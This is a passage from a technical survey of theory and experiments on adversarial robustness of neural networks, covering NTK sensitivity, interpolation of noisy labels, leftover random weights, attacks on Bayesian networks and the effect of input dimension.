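
### Why the activation function matters

The average slope E[φ′(X)] measures the size of the activation's linear part. It is about 0.61 for tanh and 0.5 for the smoothed ReLU. For an even activation, with φ(−t) = φ(t), the average slope is zero because the slopes at t and −t cancel.

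In the infinitely wide model, the kernel for two inputs z and x of length √d is, apart from a constant factor, a power series in q = (z·x)/d, and the coefficient of the linear term is E[φ′(X)]². For unrelated inputs, q is of order 1/√d. The gradient of the linear term with respect to z is its coefficient times x/d, which has length of order 1/√d, while the gradient of the quadratic term has length of order only 1/d. An unrelated training input therefore has about √d times as much influence on the model's gradient at z when the linear term is present as when it is absent.

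The same reasoning applies to NTK regression. For ReLU neurons, the kernel in the previous section is close to (z·x)/4 for nearly perpendicular inputs, so it has a linear term. With an even activation, φ′ is odd, so the linear term vanishes.

For such activations, Bombari and colleagues prove an upper bound on the sensitivity of the NTK model. Their network has two halves of k neurons, which start with the same hidden weights and have output weights 1 and −1, so the initial output is zero. The slope φ′ must not change too fast, k may be at most of order d, and the labels must be of order 1 but need not contain noise. With p = 2kd parameters and n at most of order k, Theorem 5 gives

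S(z) ≤ C · ln k · √(nd/p)

with high probability, where C is a constant. Apart from the logarithm, this matches the bound that the universal law gives for the Lipschitz constant times the input's length. The NTK model is therefore robust, in the sense of a bounded S, once p exceeds nd by logarithmic factors.

The theorem guarantees that S stays bounded only for data sets with n smaller than d, because nd/p equals n/(2k) and k is at most of order d. MNIST, by contrast, has about 77 times as many training images as pixels. Bombari and colleagues call the limit on k purely technical and leave wider networks as an open problem.

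S measures the slope only at z, so the theorem does not show that the slope stays small at every point an attacker could reach with a perturbation proportional to the input's length. An even φ reduces the sensitivity by removing the linear term, but it also makes the NTK model give the same output at z and −z. The model therefore cannot learn a linear rule or separate the two clusters around p and −p in the earlier example.

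Bombari and colleagues compared tanh with the even activation φ(x) = x² on Gaussian data with d = 1,000 and 400, 800 or 1,600 training points. In both the random-features model and the NTK model, sensitivity kept falling as the model grew for x² but levelled off for tanh. In the NTK model, it levelled off at about ten times the values for x². Tanh was also more sensitive on two classes each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The same contrast appeared between the smoothed ReLU and the cosine, which is also even. These simulations suggest that random features with an even activation can also become robust, but no theorem in the paper proves this.

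### A quadratic target and unlimited data

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, removed the effects of noise and limited data. Their networks have one hidden layer and learn from an unlimited supply of Gaussian inputs, whose typical length is √d. The labels are

f*(x) = xᵀBx − tr(B),

where B is a fixed matrix with no negative eigenvalues and tr(B) is the sum of its diagonal entries. The width m grows in proportion to d.

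They divide the mean squared error by that of a model that always outputs zero, and the mean squared length of the input gradient by that of the target's gradient. The table gives their results for quadratic activations, hidden weights of variance 1/d and m ≥ d.

| Network | Error | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 + s | s |
| Random features, m much larger than d | 1 − a² | a² |
| Lazy training of the hidden weights, without the initial random function | 0 | 1 |
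| Lazy training of the hidden weights, with the initial random function | 0 | 1 + s |
| Full training of the hidden weights | 0 | 1 |

The number s compares the random initialization with the target, and is about 1/‖B‖², where ‖B‖² is the sum of the squared entries of B. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how well the distribution of the random hidden weights matches the target. If B gives equal weight to half of all directions and zero weight to the rest, a² is 1/2, and random features learn at most half of the target's variance at any width proportional to d. If the hidden weights were drawn to match B, a would be 1.

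A fully trained network that is too narrow to learn the whole target has a larger error and a smaller gradient. For example, if B is the identity matrix and m = d/2, both are 1/2. The error and gradient also add up to 1 for random features and for lazy training without the initial function. Dohmatob and Bietti interpret this as a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

But a smaller gradient does not make the sign of the output harder to flip. For Gaussian inputs, the mean squared gradient of any quadratic function with mean zero is exactly twice the function's mean square. A network that learns only part of the target therefore has a smaller output as well as a smaller gradient, and the ratio between them is the same as for the target. When B is the identity, the target's boundary is the sphere of radius √d, and the median distance from an input to that sphere is about 0.48, or 1.7% of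 the input's length at d = 784. The target is as fragile as a random network, so any network that learns it well is too.

Full training replaces the random network's gradient with the target's, so it makes the network steeper when ‖B‖² is well above 1 and flatter when it is well below 1. In lazy training, according to Theorem 6.2, the initial random function leaves the error unchanged but adds its own squared gradient to that of the trained part. An initial function that is large relative to the target would therefore make the trained network much steeper without affecting its accuracy.

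This last result is hard to accept as stated. If the error is zero, the network equals the target, so it must also have the target's gradient. Training to the optimum on unlimited data would cancel the initial function, because the trainable part of the network can represent its negative. Dohmatob and Bietti report that simulations at d = 450 with a million training samples agree with the theorem, so the discrepancy may come from how they define the trained network.

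Their result for the last layer is easier to interpret. They represent early stopping with a penalty on large weight changes. When the penalty keeps training from reaching the optimum, part of the initial function remains and increases both the error and the gradient. This contribution disappears as the penalty goes to zero.

### Early stopping and fitting the noise

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied training with noisy labels and no adversarial examples. Their ReLU networks have at least two hidden layers, are wide enough to follow the kernel formula, and output zero at initialization. The inputs fill the unit cube [0, 1]^d, and the dimension d stays fixed as the number n of training points grows.

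They measure the adversarial risk. For a new input X, an attacker picks the point x′ within distance r of X at which the network's output differs most from the true value f*(X). The risk is the average of the squared difference. If f* has smoothness s, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has, no method can guarantee a risk of smaller order than

r^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The first term reflects how much f* itself can change within distance r, and the second is the usual error of learning from n noisy points.

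Theorem 4.2 shows that wide networks reach this optimal rate if s is larger than d/2 and training stops at time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)). Ordinary training with a well-chosen stopping time is then as robust as any method could be, up to a constant factor. The smoothness condition is mild when the input has few dimensions, but for images with 784 pixels it requires more than 392 derivatives.

If training continues until the network fits every label, and n·r^d tends to infinity, the adversarial risk grows without limit and is at least of order ln(n·r^d). The quantity n·r^d is proportional to the number of training points within the attacker's reach. The network reproduces the noise at each of these points, so the attacker can move the input to the one with the largest error. With 1,000 points in reach and Gaussian noise, the largest error is typically about 3.2 standard deviations, which gives a squared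 error of about ten times the noise variance. Hou and colleagues show that the same lower bound already holds at any training time beyond n^(1+6/d).

The argument does not depend on the kernel, because any function that passes through the noisy labels has these errors. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) proves a general version. Fitting the data to a low degree does not worsen the best achievable rate, but fitting it to a high degree, including exactly, makes the adversarial risk much larger. Hou and colleagues also examine a kernel with an added narrow spike, designed so that the model fits every noisy label while its ordinary error on new inputs goes to zero. The model's adversarial risk grows in the same way, since an attacker can move the input onto one of the spikes.

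In this setting, a model that fits the training data exactly cannot be smooth, however many parameters it has. Bubeck and Sellke's construction can fit the data with gentle bumps only because the training inputs are far apart, whereas here neighbouring points with different noise get closer together as n grows. Width alone does not determine whether a trained network is robust. The early-stopped network and the one that fits the noise have the same width and differ only in training time, and in Bombari and colleagues' simulations, models of the same size differed in robustness because of their activation functions.

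Hou and colleagues evaluated the kernel formula on a noisy sine curve in one dimension, a similar function in five dimensions and a medical data set with ten variables, for r = 0, 0.02 and 0.05. In every case the risk first fell with training time and then rose. The rise was steep in one dimension, but the risk levelled off in the other two cases. A real network with 100,000 neurons, trained on ten points, also showed this pattern, and its final output had sharp peaks at the noisy points. Since the risk also rose at r = 0, where there is no attacker, part of the increase is ordinary overfitting.

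They also tried smoothing the trained model by averaging its outputs over randomly perturbed inputs, after discarding the most extreme ones. This kept the risk stable in one dimension but worked poorly on the other data sets.

The explanation based on nearby training points probably does not carry over to images. If 784 pixel values were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the nearest of 60,000 training images would typically be more than 10 away from a new image of length 16. An attacker would need a perturbation about 65% as long as the new image to reach that training image. Real images are closer to each other than that, but the perturbations that fool image classifiers are still far shorter than the distance to another image. Hou and colleagues leave open the case where d grows with n.

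## Random weights left in directions the data never use

The theorem of Wang and colleagues covers networks in which every weight stays close to its random starting value. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi's *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) places no such limit on the weights, but assumes that the training data leave some directions of the input space unused. Training does not change the weights in those directions.

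### Why some weights never change

The network is the one Bubeck and colleagues studied, with m ReLU neurons, hidden weight vectors w_i and output weights of ±1/√m. Gradient descent trains only the hidden weights, on the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), where the label y is 1 or −1.

The output depends on w_i only through w_i·x, so its derivative with respect to w_i is a multiple of x. Each training step therefore changes w_i by a linear combination of training inputs. If all training inputs lie in a linear subspace of d − q dimensions, the part of w_i perpendicular to that subspace keeps its starting value, no matter how many inputs there are or how long training lasts.

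These leftover parts have no effect on the output at any input x₀ in the subspace, so they influence neither training nor which neurons are on at x₀. Given the set of active neurons, they are still independent Gaussian vectors, so Bubeck and colleagues' calculation of the gradient's length applies to them. If a share s of the neurons is active, the part of the gradient outside the subspace has q Gaussian coordinates of variance s/d, and its length is close to

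√(s·q/d).

Theorem 4.1 of Melamed and colleagues guarantees at least 1/√2 times this length, with probability at least 1 − e^(−q/16), at any width.

Perturbing an input in a direction the data never use moves it farther from every possible input of either class, by Pythagoras' theorem, so nothing in the data can justify a change in the network's answer.

### How short the perturbations are

If the network is close to linear around x₀, the distance to the boundary in the unused directions is the output divided by the length of the leftover gradient. The table is based on the assumption that half of the neurons are active and the output is 4.6, which corresponds to 99% confidence under the logistic loss.

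| Training data | Input dimension d | Unused dimensions q | Leftover gradient | Distance to the boundary | As a share of the input's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions | 784 | 752 | 0.69 | 6.6 | 24% |
| MNIST digits with each pixel copied into a 2 by 2 block | 3,136 | 2,352 | 0.61 | 7.5 | 13% |
| Colour images that fill half of the dimensions | 150,528 | 75,264 | 0.50 | 9.2 | 2.4% |

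The enlarged digits come from a thought experiment by Shafahi and colleagues. Since the four pixels in a block are always equal, the unused directions are the patterns that add up to zero within every block. An attacker can flip the answer with such a pattern, but averaging each block back into one pixel removes it. Melamed and colleagues mention several experimental defences that similarly project an input onto the data before classifying it.

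The distance is proportional to the output, so a network with outputs of order √d would resist short perturbations. The logistic loss makes outputs that large hard to reach, because its slope falls like e^(−output). With a single training input, doubling the training time eventually adds only about 0.7 to the output. For larger data sets, Melamed and colleagues estimate that after a number of steps polynomial in d, the smallest output on a correctly labelled training input is at most of order ln²d. This is much smaller than √d when d is very large, but at d = 784, ln²d is 44 and √d is 28.

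Other training inputs can have larger outputs. Vardi and colleagues study a different cause of adversarial examples, which is that gradient training itself tends to end at non-robust networks. In their experiments, over 90% of inputs drawn from a sphere shared the smallest output.

### One direction for all inputs

A large gradient does not prove that the answer flips. Theorem 5.1 does, for networks much narrower than the number of unused dimensions. The perturbation follows the part of Bubeck and colleagues' vector u, the signed sum of all the weight vectors, that lies outside the subspace. The direction is the same for every x₀ in the subspace, and only the sign and the length depend on x₀. The length is at most

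8√2 · |f(x₀)| · √(d/q) / s′,

where s′ is the share of neurons that are active at x₀ and have an output weight of the opposite sign to f(x₀). The theorem requires q ≥ 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), and its success probability is at least 1 − 5(m·e^(−q/16) + 1/√d).

As in Montanari and Wu's proof, each neuron's own weight vector contributes a change to its input that pushes the output towards the boundary, while its overlaps with the other weight vectors add noise. Here the first part is proportional to q/d and the noise to √(qm)/d, so when q is much larger than m, the first part exceeds the noise for every neuron. The neurons that support the current answer can then only weaken and the others can only strengthen, so the proof need not track which ones switch on or off. Melamed and colleagues could not give the same guarantee for a step along the gradient, because inactive neurons might switch on and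 counteract it.

The width condition is severe, allowing at most 3 neurons for the digits reduced to 32 dimensions and at most 111 for the colour images. With s′ = 1/4, the bound on the perturbation's length for those digits is about 46 times the output, so even at an output of 1 it exceeds the length of the image. A linear estimate along the same direction gives a length of about twice the output.

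Melamed and colleagues call the condition a limitation of their proof, and their experiments support this. They trained networks of 100 to 4,000 neurons on points along a line in the plane and on a flat grid in three dimensions, leaving only one unused dimension in each case. The decision boundary still passed close to the points in that direction. A five-layer network did the same. These networks also had biases, and training changed all their layers.

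### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

The leftover gradient is proportional to the scale of the starting weights, which suggests making them smaller. If their standard deviation is β instead of 1/√d, Theorem 6.1 bounds the leftover gradient at x₀ by β√(2sq). With β = 1/(d√2), the bound is at most 1/√d. Flipping the sign of an output of 1 would then require a perturbation about as long as the input, if the gradient stayed the same along the way. At d = 784, these starting weights are about 40 times smaller than usual.

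A short argument bounds the slope at points near x₀, which the theorem does not. At every point, the part of the gradient outside the subspace is the matrix of leftover weights times a vector of length at most 1, so its length is at most the matrix's largest singular value, which is about β(√q + √m). For β = 1/(d√2) and a width up to d, this is at most of order 1/√d, so short perturbations in the unused directions cannot flip an output of order 1. A much wider network needs smaller starting weights for the same bound.

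The other remedy is ℓ2 regularisation, a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights. Each training step of size η multiplies the weights in the unused directions by 1 − ηλ, and the data have no effect on them. After T steps, these weights are (1 − ηλ)^T times their starting size. One experiment used η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005. With those values, shrinking the weights to match the small start above would take about 37,000 steps for a 784-pixel image.

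In the low-dimensional experiments, dividing the starting weights by 3 or adding the penalty moved the boundary much farther from the data. Melamed and colleagues then trained three-layer networks on points from a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, and on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. They divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors and attacked 200 points with many gradient steps. With smaller starting weights, both attacks restricted to the unused directions and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations. The change had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace, which the theorems do not address.

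### How well real data fit the assumption

Melamed and colleagues support their assumption with a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a data set varies most. For MNIST, 86 of the 784 directions carry 90% of the variance and 153 carry 95%. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding numbers are 98 and 216 of 3,072. But the theorems require the data to lie exactly in the subspace. If 5% of an MNIST image's squared length falls outside it, the part outside has length 6 and the part inside has length 27. Training then updates the weights outside the subspace by about a quarter as much as those inside, and the proof does not limit the total of these updates.

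The exact argument depends on the span of the training inputs, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. The 60,000 MNIST images span nearly all 784 dimensions, missing only a few dozen edge pixels that are black in every image. With 60 such pixels, the leftover gradient is only about 0.2, so an image classified with 99% confidence is about 23 from the boundary, most of the image's length. The exact argument therefore explains little of the fragility of networks trained on the full images.

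Small sets of large images fit the theorem's assumption better, because n inputs span at most n dimensions. For example, 10,000 colour images of 150,528 numbers each leave at least 93% of the dimensions unused, however varied the images are. Theorem 4.1 then applies to every training image, but not to new images, which lie partly outside the span of the training images.

Curved data are harder to handle. Pictures of an object sliding across a black background form a one-dimensional family but span many dimensions. The weights in directions perpendicular to the family at one picture do not keep their starting values, because training on the other pictures changes them. In experiments in 2021, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel found that the boundaries of the trained classifiers they tested stay very close to the data. Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when this must happen for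 curved sets.

Whether random weights remain in the unused directions also depends on the optimiser and the architecture. Adam rescales each coordinate of an update separately, which generally moves the update out of the subspace spanned by the data. A convolutional first layer usually has no leftover random weights, because the image patches span all the dimensions of a filter.

### Averaging over many networks

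Networks that start from different random weights have unrelated leftover gradients, so an average over many of them should have almost no leftover gradient. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) made a similar argument for Bayesian neural networks in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*. Such a network starts with a probability distribution over weights, the prior, and training data update it to a new distribution, the posterior. The network classifies an input by averaging the predictions of many networks drawn from the posterior.

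Carbone and colleagues consider the limit of infinite width and unlimited data, where every sampled network fits the data perfectly. The loss is then zero along the whole data set, so its gradient can only point away from the data. They show that for each network there is another with the same outputs on the data but the opposite gradient. If the prior is flat enough, the two networks are equally probable. Carbone and colleagues conclude that the gradients cancel on average, so gradient attacks have no direction to follow.

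Having an opposite for each network does not prove that the gradients cancel, because networks with one gradient might be more common than networks with its opposite. Two years later the same group acknowledged that cancellation had been a conjecture. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) proves it for infinitely wide networks whose data lie in a linear subspace, for any number of training inputs.

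The leftover weights give a shorter proof that also covers finite widths. They do not affect the outputs on the training data, so their posterior distribution is the same as their prior, which is symmetric around zero for Gaussian weights. Reversing the sign of all the leftover weights reverses the leftover gradient but does not change the outputs in the subspace, so the leftover gradient is zero in an exact average over the posterior. Averaging n sampled networks reduces it to about 1/√n of its size, so for the digits reduced to 32 dimensions, 100 networks would lower it from 0.69 to 0.07.

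The cancellation applies only to directions outside the subspace. Within the subspace, the average prediction of an infinitely wide Bayesian network in a regression problem is given by a kernel formula like the one for random features, so the fragility that Bombari and colleagues proved for noisy labels can remain. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation when the data lie on a curved surface, because with many kernels only nearby training points influence a prediction, but they do not prove it.

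### Attacks on Bayesian networks

Carbone and colleagues tested their claim on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They sampled networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that approaches the exact posterior, or with variational inference, a faster approximation. As they averaged over more networks, the gradients shrank towards zero. On MNIST, with every pixel allowed to change by 0.1, the Monte Carlo networks had 97% accuracy under a 15-step attack and 85% under random noise of the same size. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished, but an attack that does less damage than random noise may not be working.

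*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) found three problems with the attack. The code applied the softmax to the networks' scores twice. With ten classes, this makes a network that is certain of its answer appear only 23% confident, which weakens the attack. The code also averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, as an attacker should. The scores were also so large that the computer rounded the gradient to zero for many images. The gradients may therefore have shrunk partly because of rounding as well as cancellation.

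After correcting these errors, Feng and colleagues attacked the same kinds of networks on MNIST again.

| Posterior sampling | Accuracy without attack | Reported accuracy under a multi-step attack | Accuracy under the corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 95.9% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 97.4% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The last two columns are not quite comparable, because Feng and colleagues give a pixel change of 0.3 for their attack, three times the 0.1 that Carbone and colleagues used.

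Feng and colleagues trained new Bayesian networks with four methods, gave them and ordinary networks the same attacks, and found no significant advantage for the Bayesian networks. Under 40-step attacks, a small convolutional network kept 0.6% accuracy on MNIST with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 1.1% with ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 6.7% and 8.0%. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 kept between 4% and 5% with the three Bayesian methods that need less computation, about the same as with ordinary training. The Bayesian networks showed no significant advantage under smaller perturbations either.

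The attacker used 10 sampled networks at each step, while the classifier averaged over 100. A perturbation that exploited only independent leftover weights would have had little effect on networks outside the attacker's samples. The attacks succeeded, which suggests that the networks largely shared the same fragile directions, as they would if those directions came from the data.

Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theory in the infinite limit. Their test of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo used only about 100,000 weights, 10,000 training images and 100 posterior samples, so it provides little evidence about exact posteriors of large networks.

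Bortolussi and colleagues point out that individual networks still disagree about inputs away from the data, even where the gradients cancel on average. A classifier could use this disagreement to reject suspicious inputs. Feng and colleagues tested rejection by total uncertainty on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. On their measure, a perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst possible one 12.5%. Their attack first changed the classifier's answer and then lowered its uncertainty. The Bayesian methods that need less computation scored between 18% and 29%, so they tended to reject the clean images first. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60% on MNIST, slightly better than chance, and 41% on Fashion-MNIST.

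## Input gradients and image size, before and after training

Daniely and Schacham tested trained networks at a single image size, and De Palma and colleagues trained at one size per data set. Wang and colleagues varied the size, but only for lazily trained networks on small digits. These experiments leave open whether ordinary trained networks become more fragile as images get larger. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues studied this question in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), two years before Daniely and Schacham's theorem. They calculated the size of the input gradient in a random network, then measured how gradients and fragility change with image size after training.

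### One gradient in two norms

The main result concerns the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. To first order, an attacker who may change each input coordinate by at most ε can change the output by up to ε times this norm. If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the change to the input, the Euclidean length of the gradient plays the same role.

At initialisation, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows like √d, which agrees with the earlier finding that its Euclidean length is of order 1. A vector of length 1 spread evenly over d coordinates has entries of size 1/√d, so their absolute values sum to √d. If the entries are Gaussian, the sum is about 0.80√d, which is 22 for the handwritten digit and 310 for the colour image. Changing every coordinate by 0.01 therefore moves the output by about 0.22 for the digit and 3.1 for the colour image, while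 the output is about 1 in size.

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that vulnerability grows in proportion to the input dimension d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this ignores the size of the weights, which shrink like 1/√d under standard initialisation, so vulnerability grows only in proportion to √d.

### Counting paths

The proof covers fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks in one calculation. It uses He initialisation, which gives each weight a variance of 2/n, where n is the number of connections entering the neuron. The factor of 2 compensates for the ReLU switching off half of the neurons. With the variance of 1/n used so far, the output and the gradient are both smaller by the same factor.

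The derivative of the output with respect to one input coordinate is a sum over all paths from that coordinate to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active, and zero otherwise. Finding the mean square of this sum takes three steps.

1. The products of two different paths average to zero. The paths start at the same input coordinate and separate at some neuron, which they leave along two connections with uncorrelated weights.
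2. The mean square of one path is a product with one factor per connection. Each factor is 2/n for the weight times 1/2 for the chance that the neuron is on, which leaves 1/n.
3. These products are also the probabilities of a random walk. The walk starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing one of the n incoming connections with equal probability at each neuron. It always ends at some input coordinate, so the probabilities of all paths add up to 1.

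The mean squared length of the gradient is therefore 1, or 2 if the output neuron has no ReLU, for any arrangement of layers. If all input coordinates also have the same pattern of connections to the output, each contributes 1/d of this total on average, and the ℓ1 norm is of order √d. Convolutional layers meet this condition except at the edges of the image. Weight sharing does not change the mean squared length, because two connections that leave the same neuron always carry different filter weights.

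The calculation assumes that each ReLU switches off half of its inputs independently of the weights. Bartlett and colleagues later proved that for fully connected networks this assumption gives the correct gradient distribution at a fixed input. The theorem does not cover residual networks, whose skip connections have fixed weights.

Average pooling, which replaces each block of *a* neighbouring values with their mean, also breaks the assumption on the weights. It uses fixed weights of 1/*a*, while random weights would have size about 1/√*a*, so each pooling layer shortens the gradient by a factor of √*a*. The output shrinks less, because ReLU values are never negative and do not cancel when averaged. If a network reduces an image to a single position by average pooling alone, the ℓ1 norm of its initial gradient no longer grows with the number of pixels. De Palma and colleagues' guarantee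 gets weaker with pooling, but this does not contradict the gradient result, because the guarantee is only a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with 60 networks, 20 of which shrank the image inside the network by average pooling, 20 by max pooling and 20 by strided convolutions. The networks with average pooling were more robust than the others, at nearly the same accuracy. But their gradients were about ten times as large after training as at initialisation, so they gained less robustness than the theory predicts.

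### Why a large gradient is not yet an adversarial example

The gradient describes the network only at the input itself. Bartlett and colleagues' very deep networks give the same answer to every input, but they satisfy the assumptions of the path calculation, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues would count them as vulnerable.

The calculation also gives only an average over random weights. In a network with ten hidden layers of one neuron each, the gradient is nonzero only when all ten neurons are on, which happens in one of every 1,024 draws on average. Its mean squared length is still the same as in a wide network. The later theorems give a lower bound on the gradient's length that holds with high probability.

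Finally, the paper measures vulnerability through the loss, but an attack can raise the loss without changing the network's answer. The paper notes that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the loss gradient but not the network's answers.

For these reasons the claim about trained networks depends on experiments. In the first set, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several defences, including gradient penalties and adversarial training with one or many attack steps. They measured the share of test images whose label changed when an attacker could move each pixel by 0.5% of its range. The average gradient norm almost completely determined this share, whichever defence they had used. Networks with small gradients also resisted multi-step attacks, so the first-order estimate accounted for most of the vulnerability in these networks.

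Adversarial training is nearly equivalent to a gradient penalty when perturbations are small. An attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the gradient norm. Training on the average of the ordinary loss and the loss under attack therefore adds a penalty of about ε/2 times the gradient norm.

### Enlarged photographs

To vary the dimension, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. This raised d, the number of inputs, from 3,072 to 196,608, and √d by a factor of eight. For each size they trained networks with eight convolutional layers of 64 channels. In the networks for larger images, they spaced out the filter weights so that each filter covered the same part of the picture and the number of weights stayed the same.

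After ordinary training, accuracy did not depend on image size. The ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on test images grew in proportion to √d, as at initialisation, and networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable to changes of 0.08% of the pixel range. As adversarial training got stronger, this growth slowed and then disappeared. Accuracy hardly fell until about the strength where the dependence on size was nearly gone. Under adversarial training, all four sizes gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, as if the network had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels.

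Melamed and colleagues' mechanism, in which random weights are left over in unused directions, probably does not explain the growth. The spaced-out filters of the first layer receive the same combinations of pixel values from an enlarged photograph as ordinary filters do from the original, so training changes the filters in every direction.

After about 50 passes through the data, the gradients on training images kept falling and no longer depended on image size, even without a defence, while those on test images grew like √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to their initial gradient properties. Part of the contrast arises because the loss gradient scales with the probability the network assigns to the wrong labels. For an image classified with 99.9% confidence, the loss gradient is at most a thousandth of the largest difference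 between the gradients of the class scores. A network can therefore have tiny loss gradients on its training images even if its class scores change steeply there.

They repeated the experiment on about 80,000 real photographs in 12 classes, this time shrinking images from 256 pixels. Vulnerability depended on size in much the same way, but adversarial training achieved a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the large images than on the shrunken ones. Adversarially trained networks benefit from the real detail in larger images but not from copied pixels.

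### Enlarged digits and the complexity of images

Shafahi and colleagues trained networks on the enlarged digits from their thought experiment, using images 28, 56 and 112 pixels on a side (784, 3,136 and 12,544 inputs). With ordinary training, the networks for larger images were far easier to fool. With adversarial training, each doubling of the side length doubled the perturbation needed to reach a given attack success rate, as their theorem on enlarged digits predicts for the best possible classifier.

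The proof of that theorem turns a classifier for one image size into a classifier for the other. A large image can be classified by averaging each block of b by b pixels and passing the result to a small-image classifier. The averaging shrinks any perturbation by at least a factor of b. A small image can be classified by copying each pixel into a b by b block and passing the result to a large-image classifier. The copying lengthens any perturbation by exactly a factor of b. Because image size makes no difference to the best classifier's robustness once perturbations are scaled by b, Shafahi and colleagues attribute the extra fragility of the ordinary networks to training.

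They then compared two data sets of almost equal dimension, the 56-by-56-pixel digits with 3,136 inputs and CIFAR-10 with 3,072. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the images, more than their dimension, explains why adversarial training works well on some data sets and badly on others. Neighbouring pixels in a digit nearly always have similar values, so the images of one class occupy a tiny part of the space, and the paper's bounds do not rule out a robust classifier there.

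The two papers are consistent. Both find that copying pixels makes ordinarily trained networks more fragile, and that adversarial training can cancel the effect. The √d growth results from random weights and ordinary training, whereas the theorem on enlarged digits is about what some classifier could achieve. The path calculation ignores the data, so it cannot explain why CIFAR-10 is harder than digits of the same size, and that difference must come from what the networks learn.

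### Measurements from 2026

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, consider the enlarged digits too simple to settle the matter. They instead shrank large photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. Their three data sets contain vegetable seeds (15 classes), food (Food-30, 30 classes) and synthetic images that the network must attribute to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB). They trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four types of training or defence, three data sets and four sizes. For each correctly classified image, they used a gradient attack of up to 5,000 steps to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

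They report the mean squared change per pixel value that is enough to fool the network on 90% of these images. Its square root is the typical change per pixel value, which is proportional to the perturbation's length divided by the image's length. If the 1/√d rule held exactly, the typical change would fall by a factor of 6.25 between images 64 and 400 pixels wide. For networks without a defence, the square roots are as follows, as a percentage of the pixel range.

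| Network | Food-30, 64 pixels | Food-30, 400 pixels | Factor | ResynthDB, 64 pixels | ResynthDB, 400 pixels | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.35% | 0.067% | 5.3 | 0.27% | 0.028% | 9.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.37% | 0.13% | 2.8 | 0.26% | 0.023% | 11.5 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 0.34% | 0.092% | 3.7 | 0.25% | 0.087% | 2.9 |
| CLIP with a small classifier | 0.20% | 0.078% | 2.6 | 0.11% | 0.022% | 5.1 |

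The typical change fell in every case, but the rate varied widely. For MobileNetV3 on Food-30, the Euclidean length of the perturbation stayed nearly constant, between 0.38 and 0.47 for pixel values from 0 to 1, as the theorems on random networks predict. On ResynthDB, two networks became fragile faster than the rule predicts. The CLIP network is a special case because it first resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so only the attacker's image changes size. All the changes in the table are smaller than one step of an 8-bit image (0.39% of the range), so saving the attacked images in that format would probably undo many of the attacks.

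Adversarial training made the networks more robust at every size on these two data sets, but the typical change still fell with image size, by a factor of 2.2 to 3.8 on Food-30 and 4.8 to 18 on ResynthDB. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had removed this trend, but they trained against perturbations of a fixed size per pixel. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues stopped each training attack as soon as it changed the label, so the perturbations in training probably shrank as the images grew.

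These measurements are upper bounds on the true distance to the boundary. Different attacks, or different settings of one attack, can return different distances, so Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Adversarial Frontiers* running several attacks and keeping the shortest result for each image. With about 4,000 passes through the network per image, their combinations matched or beat a standard set of attacks on 12 of 13 defended networks for Euclidean distance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used only one attack, so the factors in the table are distorted if that attack came closer to the true minimum at some sizes than at others.

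### The images or the networks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked whether theorems about the data could explain the trend. They added altered copies to bring each class to at least 30,000 images, enclosed each class in a box, and found that the box fills a fraction e^(−λn) of the space of n pixel values. For the vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 pixels per side and 2.91 at 96. For classes this concentrated, the probability bound of Shafahi and colleagues is negative, so it guarantees nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

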